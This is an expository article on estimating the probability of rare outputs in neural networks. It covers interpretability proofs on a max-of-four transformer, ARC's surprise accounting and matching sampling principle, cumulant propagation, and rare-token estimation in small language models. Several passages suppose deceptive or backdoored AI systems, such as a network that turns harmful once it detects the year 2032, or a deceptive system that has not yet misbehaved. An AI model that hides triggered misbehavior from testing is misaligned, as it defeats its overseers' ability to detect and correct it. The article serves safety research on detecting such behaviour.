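Gross and colleagues studied a transformer that picks the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Its one attention layer mixes information from the four positions in proportions that the network calculates from the numbers. The researchers found that each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller. The network then copies whatever it attends to into its output. In the list 40, 12, 7, 3, the 40 gets practically all the attention, so the network answers 40.

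This account is less useful when the numbers are close. In the list 40, 39, 39, 39, the 40 gets 53% of the attention and the three 39s together get 47%. Using the network's average weights, the score for 40 is only about 1.5 points higher than the score for 39. The last number in the list also affects the output directly, through a path that the account treats as negligible, but the values on that path are about 2.5 in size, so you can't tell from the account whether the network gets this list right. Only 252 lists, about one in 67,000, consist of one number and three copies of the number just below it. Ignoring them hardly changes the accuracy, but you would expect a rare failure to occur in lists like these.

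The usual tests of a circuit also give little information about rare failures. When Gross and colleagues removed the part of the attention calculation that depends on a number's position in the list, average accuracy rose from 99.92% to 99.93%, and they reasonably concluded that this part was unimportant. But the same change cut the average error rate from 0.08% to 0.07%, a reduction of roughly an eighth.

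A proof can't ignore close cases. If it is too crude to settle them, it has to count them as failures.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Error rate still possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Try every input | 2^47 | 99.92% | 0.08% |
| Treat the network's paths separately | 2^25 | 95.3% | 4.7% |
| Also use what the researchers learned about the weights | 2^21 | 70.2% | 29.8% |
| The same, without one algebraic trick | 2^21 | 34.9% | 65.1% |
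| Simplify the direct path, with a careful limit on the error | 2^21 | 63.3% | 36.7% |
| The same, with a crude limit on the error | 2^21 | 0.0003% | Nearly 100% |

Even the second proof leaves open an error rate nearly 60 times the true one.

The algebraic trick raises the guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2% by reducing the looseness that comes from bounding parts of a score separately. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts that depend on the same input. When the input is 1, the first part is 10 and the second is within 0.1 of −10. When the input is 2, the first part is 0 and the second is within 0.1 of 0. The score is never below −0.1. But a proof that adds the worst value of each part gets 0 − 10.1 = −10.1, because it uses input 2 for the first part and input 1 for the second. If you first move the second part's average for each input into the first part, the worst case becomes −0.1. To know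 that this will help, someone has to notice that the second part hardly depends on anything other than the input.

The researchers had less success with the network's small irregularities. Its attention scores come almost entirely from one simple pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next. But the scores are a product of several matrices. When the researchers simplified each matrix separately and assumed the worst possible combination of errors, the limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy guarantee worthless. For example, a hundred errors of size 1 could add up to 100, but if their signs are random, the total is typically about 10.

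Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, human-readable reason why such errors don't pile up. In slides for a talk, *Guarantees driven mechanistic interpretability*, Gross writes that most existing work glosses over small noise, and asks whether anyone even wants an explanation of it. Slides from the Topos Institute (2024) list noise and exponential growth in the number of layers among the open problems for proofs about larger networks.

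### Approximating the errors

Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, gave up the guarantee and approximated the errors. The network he studied reads a list of ten different numbers instead of four, although ARC presents his work as an explanation of the same model. There are about 5.5 × 10^17 such ten-number lists, too many to try. Wu also estimated the average probability that the network gives to the right answer, not how often its top choice is right. His results are therefore not directly comparable with the proofs.

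Wu estimates the probability of the right answer separately for each possible value of the largest number, then averages the estimates, weighting each by how often that value is the largest. For each value, he calculates from the weights how the attention scores vary for the largest number and for the other nine. He treats the nine as independent and works out how much attention the largest number gets. He then combines this with what the network copies, again assuming independence, to get the spread of each output score and, from that, the probability of the right answer.

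To keep the calculation short, he stores the distribution of each quantity as ten numbers, the average of the lowest tenth of its values, the average of the next tenth, and so on. To add two quantities, he adds each of the first's ten numbers to each of the second's, sorts the 100 sums and averages them in groups of ten.

The trained network's true accuracy is 0.99990, and Wu's estimate is 0.99992. The two are very close, but the estimate understates the error rate by 20%. Wu also tested 100 copies of the network with random noise added to every parameter, and his estimates for these were about 2.5 percentage points too high on average. Sampling would need at most 400 random runs to reach a standard error that small.

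The estimates also fall when Wu stores more than ten numbers per quantity, and this matters much more for rare outputs. The highest tenth of a bell curve averages about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, whereas a one-in-a-billion value is about 6 standard deviations above it. With ten groups, the rare value is averaged with the rest of the top tenth. Giving it its own group would take a billion groups, and adding two quantities would then take 10^18 steps.

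Wu's estimator takes the attention scores directly from the weights, so his number doesn't come from the readable account. The estimator would run unchanged on a network that attended to the smallest number. It also may not count as an understanding in ARC's sense. Wu hadn't added up its surprise, but he strongly suspected that it exceeded his budget, which is roughly the number of parameters. His network has 8,512 parameters, and three of the tables that the estimator calculates from them have 4,096 entries each. If each entry counts as a separate finding, those three tables alone exceed the budget.

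### The other 0.1%

Someone can understand nearly everything a network does and still know almost nothing about a tail probability. If they completely understand its behavior on 99.9% of inputs and see nothing dangerous there, the probability of dangerous behavior could still be anything from zero to one in a thousand, depending on the remaining inputs. That unexplained 0.1% is a thousand times as large as a one-in-a-million probability and a million times as large as a one-in-a-billion probability.

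It could greatly reduce the number of test runs needed, though. If you can easily tell which inputs belong to the unexplained 0.1%, you can run the network only on those. By the rule of three, 3,000 clean runs put the probability of dangerous behavior below one in a thousand within that group, and so below one in a million overall. Ordinary sampling would take three million runs to reach the same bound.

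Interpretability results don't usually identify a set of inputs like this. The 99.2% figure for the four neurons in M16,10 is a share of the variation in their activations, not a share of the inputs. The figure would be the same whether the reader's formula was slightly wrong on every input or exactly right on 99.2% of inputs and useless on the rest. If the errors follow one bell curve across all inputs, large errors, meaning those of more than half the activation's standard deviation, occur about once in 44 million inputs. If the errors are confined to 0.8% of inputs, where they vary as much as the activation itself, large ones occur about once in 200 inputs.

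Explanations that people can't read also leave things out, and ARC's estimator fills the gaps by presuming independence. A circuit diagram normally comes with no rule for handling what it omits, but someone could add the same presumption to it. The presumption would be no more or less reliable there than in ARC's estimator.

### Finding a mechanism without pricing it

Deciding whether to deploy a system doesn't always require a probability. Someone who found the date check in Xu's example could refuse to deploy the system without estimating anything. But finding the date check wouldn't rule out other dangerous mechanisms, so a partial explanation can be reason enough to reject a system, but it can't show that the system is safe.

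Sometimes people can read the probability off the circuit as well. Jane Street's *Can you reverse engineer our neural network* describes how people solved the trading firm's puzzle network. Near the end, the network compares 16 bytes (numbers from 0 to 255) with 16 target values. For a byte *v* and its target *x*, it calculates *v* − *x* − 1, *v* − *x* and *v* − *x* + 1, replaces negative values with zero, and adds the three with weights 1, −2 and 1. The sum is 1 if the byte matches its target and 0 otherwise. The last neuron adds the 16 sums and subtracts 15, so it fires only if every byte matches.

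If all values of the 16 bytes are equally likely, the neuron fires with probability 1 in 2^128, or about 3 × 10^−39, which is too small to estimate by sampling. But the rest of the network determines the bytes and might make the target values more or less likely. Puzzle networks are also designed to be solvable, which is not a goal of training.

### What interpretability researchers want

ARC released AlgZoo during what it calls a debate between "pragmatic" and "ambitious" visions of interpretability. ARC thinks researchers on the ambitious side have put too little effort into fully understanding slightly complex models, compared with partly understanding enormously complex ones.

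In a footnote to *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says that ambitious interpretability is quite similar to ARC's agenda, especially when the aim is an explanation strong enough to train a model against. He groups less ambitious work with attempts to detect misalignment or to understand how models generalize from training. A researcher with those aims may not need a tail probability, since finding a bad mechanism could be enough. But ARC and Christiano are describing a rival to ARC's own approach, and Christiano thinks ARC's is significantly more likely to succeed.

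Gross and colleagues do want numbers, and they suggest that future work might replace worst-case limits with heuristic estimates of the typical case, which would be close to what ARC does. ARC's work also overlaps with interpretability. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), which studies networks with random weights, describes its method as a way of reasoning about a network's mechanisms, much like interpretability methods. ARC also describes its AlgZoo analysis, which produced the 1-in-13,000 error rate for M2,2, as "relatively traditional mechanistic interpretability".

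Readable circuit analysis can supply a small probability when the account is complete, or when there is good reason to trust the guess about whatever it leaves out. But for large models, present methods can't predict even common outputs. Christiano notes that GPT-5.6, an OpenAI language model, solves a high proportion of randomly generated math problems, but that nobody can predict that proportion by analyzing how the model works.

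"Never" might still be true of models that size if, as Neyman expects, their structure is too complex for people to read. M16,10 is weak evidence for this, because ARC also lacks an algorithm that can estimate that model's accuracy as well as sampling does.

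## Whether a good score tells us about rare outputs

Knowing a network's structure can greatly reduce the number of runs needed to estimate the probability of a rare output. Neyman's detector fires only when three independent one-in-a-million conditions all hold, which has a probability of 10^−18. ARC calculates that someone who knows this structure can estimate that probability with about 3 million runs.

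Three million runs is close to the minimum. Even if you check all three conditions on every run, there is about a 14% chance that one of them never appears, which would make the estimated product zero. With 100 million runs, each condition appears about 100 times, and the estimate is typically within about 17% of the true value. Seeing all three conditions together would take 10^18 or so runs, which is ten billion times as many.

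Hilton describes a network that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. Testers can't write a 2032 newspaper that triggers the bad behavior, because they always get some detail wrong, such as the president's name. But they can fill in the details at random. If three neurons each check one detail, and the network misbehaves only when all three fire, an algorithm could estimate how often random details would make all three fire, even if nobody has found an input that does. Developers could then train the network to lower that estimate.

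### How little correlation it takes

The answer of 10^−18 depends on the conditions being independent. The probability is one in a million if they always hold together, and zero if they exclude one another.

A very small correlation can change the answer. Suppose one input in a billion triggers all three conditions because of a shared cause. Each condition still holds for about one input in a million, since the shared cause adds only 0.1% to its frequency, and the correlation between any two conditions is about 0.001. But the probability of all three is now one in a billion, which is a billion times the original estimate. Real newspapers from 2032 would be such a cause, because all their details would be right at once.

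Neyman's example only requires the conditions to be independent up to small random variation that nobody could predict from the structure. For a tail probability, that variation has to be extremely small. Ordinary sampling also wouldn't easily find the shared cause, because two of the conditions would hold together only about once in a billion runs. By the time you saw that, you could have seen the catastrophe itself. If you could produce on demand inputs that meet the first condition, a few thousand would be enough, because the second condition would hold for about one in a thousand of them.

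Checking the conditions in pairs isn't enough either. Even if every pair occurs together exactly as often as independence predicts, once in 10^12 inputs, the probability of all three can be anything from zero to 10^−12. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) raises a similar objection to a method that splits a language model's activations into two parts and recombines them. The method requires the parts to be independent but ensures only that they are uncorrelated.

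An estimator can also miss a connection between two values if it doesn't keep track of how the network calculated them. ARC describes a network that computes a complicated yes-or-no function of its input in one layer, computes it again in the next, and outputs 1 if the two answers agree. They always do, but an estimator that models one layer at a time treats them as separate coin flips and estimates a 50% chance of agreement. If a detector fired only when 30 different checks like this all passed, the same estimator would assign a probability of about one in a billion to something that happens every time.

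### What the score leaves out

A low total surprise would be reassuring if it showed that an explanation had found the connections that matter for rare outputs, but whether it does depends on which outputs you score. The figures below follow from ARC's formula but are not ARC's own.

Suppose you score an explanation on a million runs in which the bad output never appears. If the explanation gives the bad output a probability of *p*, each run has a surprise of log2(1/(1 − *p*)), or about 1.44*p* bits when *p* is small. If *p* is one in a billion, the total surprise over the million runs is about 0.0014 bits. If *p* is zero, the total is 0 bits. So if the true probability is one in a billion, an explanation that wrongly rules out the bad output scores better than the correct one by about 0.0014 bits.

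Including a fact that could equally well have gone either way adds one bit to the surprise of an explanation. If the fact only changes the estimated probability of a rare output from zero to one in a billion, including it makes the score worse, so an explanation that minimizes total surprise on these runs would leave it out.

The result is very different if you score every possible input. With 40 yes-or-no inputs, there are 2^40 (about 1.1 trillion) combinations, and a one-in-a-billion output occurs on roughly 1,100 of them. An explanation that gives the right rate but doesn't identify the exceptions leaves 29.9 bits of surprise for each one, or about 32,900 bits in all. The remaining inputs add another 1,600, for a total of about 34,500.

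An explanation that puts the rate of the rare output at one in a trillion leaves about 43,800 bits of surprise, and one that rules the output out leaves an infinite number. If someone could identify the exact trigger using 50 bits, the total would fall to 50, so getting the rare output right improves the score by thousands of bits.

But to calculate this score, you have to know how many exceptions there are. Running the network on all 2^40 inputs would take about 13 days at a million runs per second, and would also measure the probability directly. Checking every input is infeasible for a language model. Even if the model reads just ten tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10^47 possible prompts. This problem doesn't arise in ARC's worked example because the circuit has only 256 possible inputs and the score covers all of them.

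### Twenty bits that change the answer sevenfold

The two ways of scoring can give different results about an important fact. ARC considers a system that acts catastrophically whenever its inputs satisfy a logical formula. The formula is a list of clauses that must all hold. One clause might be "*x*₁ is TRUE, or *x*₃ is FALSE, or *x*₄ is TRUE". A clause with three different variables fails for only one of the eight combinations of values, so it holds with probability 7/8. If the clauses are independent, a formula with *C* clauses holds with probability (7/8)^*C*. For ARC's sample formula with three clauses, this gives 67%, while the true figure is 62.5%.

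With 155 clauses, the estimate is about one in a billion. But suppose one variable appears in 20 of the clauses, and each of those clauses holds if the variable is TRUE. The variable is TRUE half the time, and then only the other 135 clauses are in doubt. This raises the estimate to about 7.4 in a billion.

If each of those 20 appearances was equally likely to be the other way around, noticing the pattern takes 20 bits. Over a million clean runs, noticing it removes no surprise and adds about 0.009 bits, because it makes the bad output seem more likely. The best-scoring explanation therefore omits the pattern. But if you score every input, the same pattern saves about 13,000 bits, assuming the formula has 40 variables and the higher estimate is right.

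An explanation can therefore score well on sampled runs and still give a badly wrong tail estimate. More runs would help, but the pattern saves more than the 20 bits it adds only after about 1.7 billion runs, when the catastrophe would already have appeared about 12 times.

### Hilton's two proposals

In 2024 a reader asked Hilton how anyone would use surprise accounting in practice. In the circuit example, you start by checking every input, so you know the circuit always outputs TRUE. With a real network, you only suspect that it will never do something bad, and it isn't clear what you are supposed to explain.

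Hilton's first suggestion was to explain something that sampling can establish, such as "the bad output has a probability below one in a million". You would look for the explanation with the lowest total surprise, then see how unlikely the bad output is under that explanation. He thought this would work for the circuit. If you knew only that it outputs TRUE on at least 99% of inputs, the 23-bit explanation would probably still be the best one, and it shows that the circuit outputs TRUE on every input.

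The totals support his claim. At a threshold of 99%, which allows up to two FALSE outputs out of 256, the partial explanations still total between about 56 and 96 bits. But this result depends on the threshold being so high. If you knew only that the circuit outputs TRUE on at least 80% of inputs, noticing the final OR gate would bring the total down to about 6 bits. That is lower than the proof's total, even though this explanation predicts that the output is FALSE a quarter of the time.

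Catastrophes pose a more basic problem because their absence may need no explanation. The circuit's behavior needed explaining because, without an explanation, each TRUE had only a 50% chance. But nobody would expect a network with random weights to design a doomsday device, and ARC itself argues that catastrophic actions are too complex for an AI system to take by chance. An empty explanation may therefore already put the probability of catastrophe far below one in a million, which leaves so little surprise that no other explanation can do noticeably better. The same empty explanation would score just as well for a deceptive system that had not yet misbehaved.

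Hilton's second suggestion avoids this by starting with the network's loss, the measure of error that training reduces. A low loss is very surprising for a random network, so explaining it should require a detailed account of what the network does. You would then adjust the explanation using an objective focused on the relevant rare outputs. Hilton compared this to fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing network further for a particular purpose. The reader suggested thinking of the extra bits as those needed to explain the rare behavior to someone who already has the general explanation.

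The first stage could still leave out the part that matters. ARC gives the example of a "lethality" feature, which could reveal a lot about catastrophes but is nearly useless for describing ordinary inputs. Suppose this feature saves 20 bits on one input in a million, an average of 0.00002 bits per input. A feature that saves half a bit on one input in ten saves 2,500 times as much on average, so an explanation of limited size will include it first.

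The second stage is supposed to correct this, but it needs an objective that works without examples of the rare output. ARC has looked at a modified sparse autoencoder that models each layer using its model of the layer before, and calculates without sampling how well the features fit. In principle, the result can depend on events that a sample would miss. But ARC's measure of fit is an average over inputs, so a very rare event has very little effect on it. ARC would like to replace it with a measure more sensitive to the chance of a catastrophe, and calls defining one a major open question.

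Hilton added that ARC had more ideas about events too rare to sample, and was considering objectives other than surprise accounting for them.

### From bits to errors

By October 2025 ARC had moved in that direction. Hilton said in a talk that ARC had made some progress on defining explanations in terms of bits of surprise, but had always found it confusing why a particular formal requirement was necessary. He now preferred to judge an explanation by what it lets you estimate, and questioned what use an explanation would be if it didn't let you estimate anything.

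ARC therefore looks mainly at how an estimate's mean squared error falls as computation increases, and compares this with sampling. M2,2, the 10-parameter network, does well on this measure too. ARC's analysis gives the network's error rate, about 1 in 13,000, after a handful of calculations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs for the same precision.

This test is more natural for rare outputs because it compares the estimate directly with the probability you want to know. You don't have to choose a reference class or decide which findings count as new. It also reveals when an estimator is too slow to be useful. But it doesn't show whether the explanation amounts to a full understanding, and someone still has to measure the true probability to calculate the error.

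### The matching sampling principle

The matching sampling principle turns this comparison into a conjecture. Suppose a network takes a context and a random input, and you want its average output for a given context. Sampling would run the network on *N* random inputs and average the results. ARC conjectures that every type of network has an estimator, and that every network of that type has an explanation at most proportional in length to its parameters, such that the following hold for every *N*:

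1. The estimator takes at most a constant multiple of the time needed to run the network *N* times.
2. Its squared error, averaged over random contexts, is no greater than the average variance of the network's output divided by *N*.
3. It is mechanistic.

(The random context prevents the explanation from simply storing the answer.)

The second condition limits the estimator's error to what you would expect from sampling. An output that occurs with probability *p* has variance *p*(1 − *p*), so with only one context, the error can be at most the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*N*. For an output with a 30% probability and 10,000 runs, that is just under half a percentage point.

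ARC asks only that mechanistic estimates match the accuracy of sampling because, for some networks, they can't do much better. Neyman returns to the circuit whose output depends on the 1,024 combinations of its first ten inputs, with no pattern to which ones give TRUE. With time to check only 512 of them, the mechanistic estimator guesses 50% for the rest. Its typical error is about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for sampling. With time for all 1,024, its answer is exact, while sampling is still typically off by 1.6 points. But the advantage is modest as long as a large share of the combinations remains unchecked.

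### When zero is accurate enough

For rare outputs, an estimate of zero can be as accurate as sampling. If an output has probability *p*, an estimate of zero has a squared error of *p*², while an estimate from *N* samples has an expected squared error of *p*(1 − *p*)/*N*. Zero is therefore at least as accurate whenever *p* is no greater than 1/(*N* + 1), or about 1/*N*. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* notes the same threshold.

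If an output has a probability of one in a billion and the budget is a million runs, the principle allows an error of about 32 in a billion, so the estimator can return anything from zero to 33 in a billion. With a hundred million runs, it can still return zero. With ten billion, it must return between about 0.7 and 1.3 in a billion, but sampling with that many runs would produce the output about ten times.

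Averaging over contexts weakens the requirement further. Suppose an output has a 50% probability in one context out of a thousand and a one-in-a-billion probability in each of the others. With a budget of a million runs, that one context raises the allowed typical error across all contexts to about 16 in a million, which is about 16,000 times the output's probability in the other contexts. An estimator could meet the requirement by being accurate in that one context and returning zero in the rest.

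An estimate of zero would be useless for ARC's purposes. ARC says its estimates don't have to be very accurate, because deceptive systems should behave catastrophically much more often than benign ones. If a deceptive system behaves catastrophically once in a billion inputs and a benign one once in 10^15, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten could still distinguish them. Estimating zero for both would meet the standard at a million runs but hide the difference. Developers also can't use training to lower an estimate that is already zero, and a red team can't use it to find inputs that make a catastrophe more likely.

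Part of the problem is that squared error hardly distinguishes between very small numbers. In experiments on language models, Hilton and his colleagues instead used the Itakura–Saito loss, which is more suitable for tiny probabilities. For a true probability *p* and an estimate *q*, the loss is *p*/*q* − ln(*p*/*q*) − 1, so it depends only on the ratio *p*/*q*. The table compares three ways of scoring an estimate when the true probability is one in a billion.

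| Estimate | Squared error | Average extra surprise over a billion runs | Itakura–Saito loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 10^−18 | Infinite | Infinite |
| One in a trillion | About 10^−18 | 8.5 bits | 992 |
| One in a billion | 0 | 0 bits | 0 |
| One in a million | About 10^−12 | 1,431 bits | 5.9 |

If an output's true probability is one in a billion, an estimate of one in a million has about a million times the squared error of an estimate of zero. The Itakura–Saito loss instead penalizes an estimate that is a thousand times too low much more than one that is a thousand times too high. That seems right for catastrophes, since a false alarm normally does less harm than a missed catastrophe.

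Surprise also depends on the ratio between the estimate and the truth, but it is multiplied by how often the output occurs. The 8.5 bits in the second row would be 0.0085 over a million runs instead of a billion. The infinite value for an estimate of zero is also an average over every possible set of runs. About 999 times out of 1,000, the output would not occur in a million runs, and an estimate of zero would get the best score in the table.

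### Why ARC hopes to do better than sampling

An estimator has to beat sampling to be useful for tail probabilities. ARC expects a mechanistic estimator that matches sampling on every network to do substantially better than sampling on highly structured networks, such as trained ones, at least when the budget isn't too large. The detector with three conditions shows how large the gain could be.

The order of the steps in the conjecture gives this hope some support, because the explanation has to be the same for every *N*. An explanation that omitted the three-part structure might pass at a million runs, but it would fail once *N* was large enough to make an estimate of zero unacceptable. So whatever the estimator needs for the rare output must already be in the explanation when *N* is small. But the conjecture doesn't guarantee that the estimator can use it quickly. The principle could be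 true even if working out the structure's consequences took as long as waiting for the output to appear.

For some networks, no feasible method is likely to give an accurate tail estimate. Most computer scientists believe that no efficient algorithm can always tell whether a logical formula like ARC's has a solution. Suppose a network acts catastrophically only when its input is a solution to such a formula. A computer could try every combination of 40 variables, but with many hundreds, in the hardest cases, nobody could distinguish a catastrophe probability of zero from a tiny positive one.

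ARC accepts this and aims for a reasonable guess instead. Suppose there are *K* possible inputs, and a function is equally likely to output 1 on exactly one of them or on none. If you can't tell which, ARC considers 1/(2*K*) a reasonable estimate of the probability that a uniformly random input produces a 1. The estimate is never exactly right, because the true probability is either zero or 1/*K*, but it is right on average. Its mean squared error is half that of guessing zero, and it does not rule out a catastrophe, as guessing zero would.

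ARC hopes that deliberate misbehavior in AI systems won't be hidden this well from someone who knows how training produced the network. An estimator with access to all the information used in training could start by treating the network as random and revise its estimate as training adds structure. It would only have to notice when training had selected a network that would misbehave, not solve every logical formula. It would fail if an important connection existed in the world but not in the network or its training, such as a link between two events that the system had never learned about. ARC answers that it needs to understand the inputs only as well as the AI system does, since a system can't base a plan on a connection it doesn't know about, but this argument covers only deliberate misbehavior, not accidents.

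So far, the evidence that mechanistic estimates can beat sampling on trained networks comes from very small ones. ARC's analysis of M2,2 easily beats sampling, but its analysis of the 32-parameter M4,3 only roughly matches it, and ARC has yet to match sampling on the 432-parameter M16,10. ARC has beaten sampling on rare outputs of larger networks with random weights, but those networks have no learned structure to exploit. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) beat naive sampling on small trained language models, but its methods still required running the model on sampled inputs. Hilton said in 2025 that ARC had not shown the matching sampling principle to be true for realistic transformers, because an estimator would have to find and use all the structure learned in training.

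## Rare-output estimates obtained so far from network internals

M2,2's error rate of about 1 in 13,000 seems to be the only rare-output probability anyone has estimated from an explanation with a published score in bits. Researchers have estimated the probabilities of rarer outputs in larger networks, but with much less explanation, and sometimes none. They judged those estimates by their accuracy and the amount of computation they took, not by surprise.

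### Single tokens, down to one in a billion

Wu and Hilton worked with three small transformers of one, two and four layers, trained on web text and code. The rare output was always a single token, and the task was to estimate how often the model ranks it as the most likely next token, given random inputs of a certain kind.

"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" used eight kinds of input, each 21 to 34 tokens long. One was a string of hexadecimal characters, and another was "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" followed by random capital letters and punctuation. Each random token was drawn independently, so most inputs were gibberish. To find the true probabilities, the paper ran each model on 2^32 inputs of each kind (about 4.3 billion) and picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method was limited to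 2^16 runs (65,536), so few that ordinary sampling would almost always return zero.

Even the reference figures are imprecise at the bottom of this range. A token with a one-in-a-billion probability appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its measured probability could easily be off by half.

One of the methods, quadratic logit decomposition, recombines parts of existing runs to get more samples. Each run ends in a vector of 512 numbers, from which the model calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary. The method splits each vector into a part *a* along one chosen direction and a part *b* containing the rest. It assumes that the two parts are independent, so that any *a* could have occurred with any *b*. Pairing each of 65,536 *a* parts with each of 65,536 *b* parts gives 2^32 made-up vectors without running the model again. The estimate is the share of those vectors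 for which the target token gets the highest score.

Suppose a network produces the target output exactly when two internal values, *a* and *b*, are both extreme, and each is extreme once in 1,000 runs. If they are independent, the target output occurs once in a million runs. A sample of 10,000 runs probably won't include one where both are extreme, but it will contain about ten extreme values of *a* and ten of *b*. Pairing every sampled *a* with every sampled *b* gives 100 million combinations, of which about 100 produce the target output, so the estimate is one in a million.

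For any given *b*, the values of *a* that put the target on top form a single range, so a computer can sort the *a*'s once and count how many fall inside each *b*'s range without checking every pair.

The choice of direction matters more, because if *b* alone decided whether the target won, pairing it with different *a*'s would add nothing. Wu and Hilton look for a direction in which both parts contribute about equally. They rescale the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction, then use the direction of the smallest vector that makes the target win. The rescaling makes *a* and *b* uncorrelated across the sample, though not necessarily independent.

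Quadratic logit decomposition did better than naive sampling but worse than both versions of importance sampling. Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the rare output more common, then corrects for the change. If an input is now 1,000 times as likely, each hit on it counts as a thousandth of a hit. The first version favored tokens that, on average, raised the target's score, and it did better on the smaller models. The second took a random walk through the inputs, changing one token at a time, and did better on the larger models. Wu and Hilton think this is because interactions between tokens matter more in those models.

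These comparisons overstate the accuracy of all the methods. Many raw estimates were zero, which the Itakura–Saito loss can't score, so Wu and Hilton adjusted every estimate with a formula containing three fitted constants. For each token, they fitted the constants to the true probabilities of the other 255. Someone estimating the chance of a catastrophe wouldn't have 255 similar catastrophes with known probabilities. The results are therefore better evidence of which method carries the most information about rare outputs than of how accurate an unadjusted estimate would be.

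The explanation behind quadratic logit decomposition consists of only one direction and one claim of independence, and it leaves out how the layers produced the vector. It isn't mechanistic in ARC's sense, because it assumes that the sampled vectors represent the rest. Wu and Hilton scored the estimates, not the explanation, and it isn't obvious how they would have counted the explanation's bits. A fixed rule determines the direction, but the rule uses 512 averages and 131,328 variances and covariances measured from the runs.

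Wu and Hilton remain interested in quadratic logit decomposition, even though it did worse than importance sampling, because importance sampling has to find at least one input that produces the rare output. Nobody could find an input that makes a cryptographic hash produce a chosen output, but treating the output as random would still give its probability. Training a model to lower an importance sampling estimate also amounts to ordinary adversarial training, where developers find bad inputs and train on them. Developers could train a model to lower an estimate from quadratic logit decomposition without finding a bad input.

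### Fitting a distribution to the activations

Quadratic logit decomposition belongs to a family of methods that fit a distribution to a network's activations and then estimate a probability from its tail. The simplest method Wu and Hilton tried fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score. It did barely better than guessing the same probability for every token.

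A curve fitted to ordinary inputs can easily miss an unusual network state that never occurred in the sample. The layer-by-layer models in ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* could still include such a state because the weights imply it, but they can lose information about connections between layers.

ARC has since made a version of the layer-by-layer approach work, for networks that have learned nothing.

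### How cumulant propagation works

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* is about multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which every neuron takes all the outputs of the previous layer as input. The weights and the network's inputs are drawn at random from a bell curve. The task is to estimate the average output of one particular network from its weights, without running it.

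The algorithm describes the activations by their cumulants, which are numbers that summarize the shape of a distribution. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Cumulants of third order and above measure how far the distribution is from a bell curve, and they are all zero for an exact bell curve. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Start with the inputs, which have averages of 0, variances of 1 and no other nonzero cumulants.
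2. At each weighted sum, calculate the new cumulants from the old ones and the weights. The formula for this step is exact.
3. Where the network replaces negative totals with zero, calculate the new cumulants from a series, and stop after a few terms.
4. Repeat for every layer, then read off the averages at the output.

For example, suppose one neuron's total is *x* and another's is 0.6*x* + 0.8*y*, where *x* and *y* are independent inputs. Both totals have a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.6. After negative totals are set to zero, each neuron's average is 0.399. The series for their new covariance gives 0.150 after one term, 0.1786 after two and 0.1795 after three. The exact value is 0.1796, so stopping early causes little error.

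Suppose a neuron in the next layer subtracts the first output from the second. Its total has an average of 0 and a variance of 0.322. If the total followed a bell curve, the neuron's average output would be 0.227, but it is actually 0.178. The bell curve fits poorly because both earlier neurons are off more than a third of the time, which makes the total exactly zero. Tracking higher-order cumulants captures some of this departure from a bell curve. The bell curve also fits much better in wide networks, where a neuron adds up hundreds of such values.

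That is why the method suits wide networks. According to ARC's analysis, if *n* is the width and the algorithm tracks cumulants up to order *K*, the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*^*K*. But the number of cumulants grows quickly with the order. A layer of 256 neurons has 256 averages, 65,536 entries in its covariance table and 16.8 million in its third-order table. ARC found a compressed form for tables of third order and above that can be used at every step of the calculation and cuts the work by a factor of about *n*.

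The method also needs a separate correction for neurons paired with themselves. Two different neurons in a layer 256 wide typically have a correlation of roughly 1/16, so two terms of the series leave out less than one part in 100,000 of their covariance. A neuron's correlation with itself is 1, so the same two terms leave out about 3% of its variance. Uncorrected, this error would be much larger than the others and wouldn't shrink as the network gets wider. When ARC removed this correction and a related one, the method's error stopped falling with width.

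Formulas for the average and variance of a neuron like this date to at least 1999, and other researchers had passed covariances through whole networks before ARC's work. ARC extended the calculation to cumulants of any order and worked out how fast the error falls.

### The gain on random networks

For a network of width *n*, a sampled estimate with squared error ε² takes about 1/ε² runs, each with about *n*² multiplications per layer. ARC's best algorithm needs about *n*/ε² operations in total, a factor of *n* fewer than sampling. At a width of 256, sampling takes 65,536 runs to reach a squared error of 1/65,536, while the algorithm would need about as much computation as 256 runs, ignoring constant factors. The proof holds at that accuracy or better, for a fixed depth, and for neurons that apply a polynomial instead of cutting off negative values.

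The experiments used the usual cutoff at zero. With four hidden layers and a width of 256, the algorithms beat sampling across compute budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. ARC reports that in some cases they matched sampling's squared error with less than 1/100 of the floating-point operations.

The main weakness is that the algorithms do worse on deeper networks. The gain was around 1,000-fold with two hidden layers and 10- to 100-fold with four. With eight, the algorithm did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants. ARC conjectures that the squared error at order *K* grows like (*L*/*n*)^*K* for *L* hidden layers, so doubling the depth at third order would multiply it by eight. The algorithms are also often slower than sampling in wall-clock time, because operations that add little to the count take most of the time. ARC says it made no serious attempt to speed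 them up.

For rare outputs, ARC changed the network's last step to return 1 if a neuron's total exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise. It tested 205 random networks of width 256. The algorithm used about as much computation as *N* = 5,695 sampled runs, and its relative error was under 30% for probabilities 100 times lower than 1/*N*, or about 1 in 570,000. Sampling would need over six million runs to match that error, enough for the output to occur about 11 times. The algorithm outperformed every other method ARC tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower than 1/*N*, or about 1 in 57 million.

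This is the clearest case so far of a tail probability deduced from a network's weights. However, the event is still more likely than one in a billion, and its probability is relatively easy to estimate. In a random network, a neuron's total exceeds 3 when many small contributions happen to push in the same direction, and a nearly bell-shaped distribution describes this well. By contrast, if a system checked the date and then turned against people, that rare output would come from a specific mechanism learned in training.

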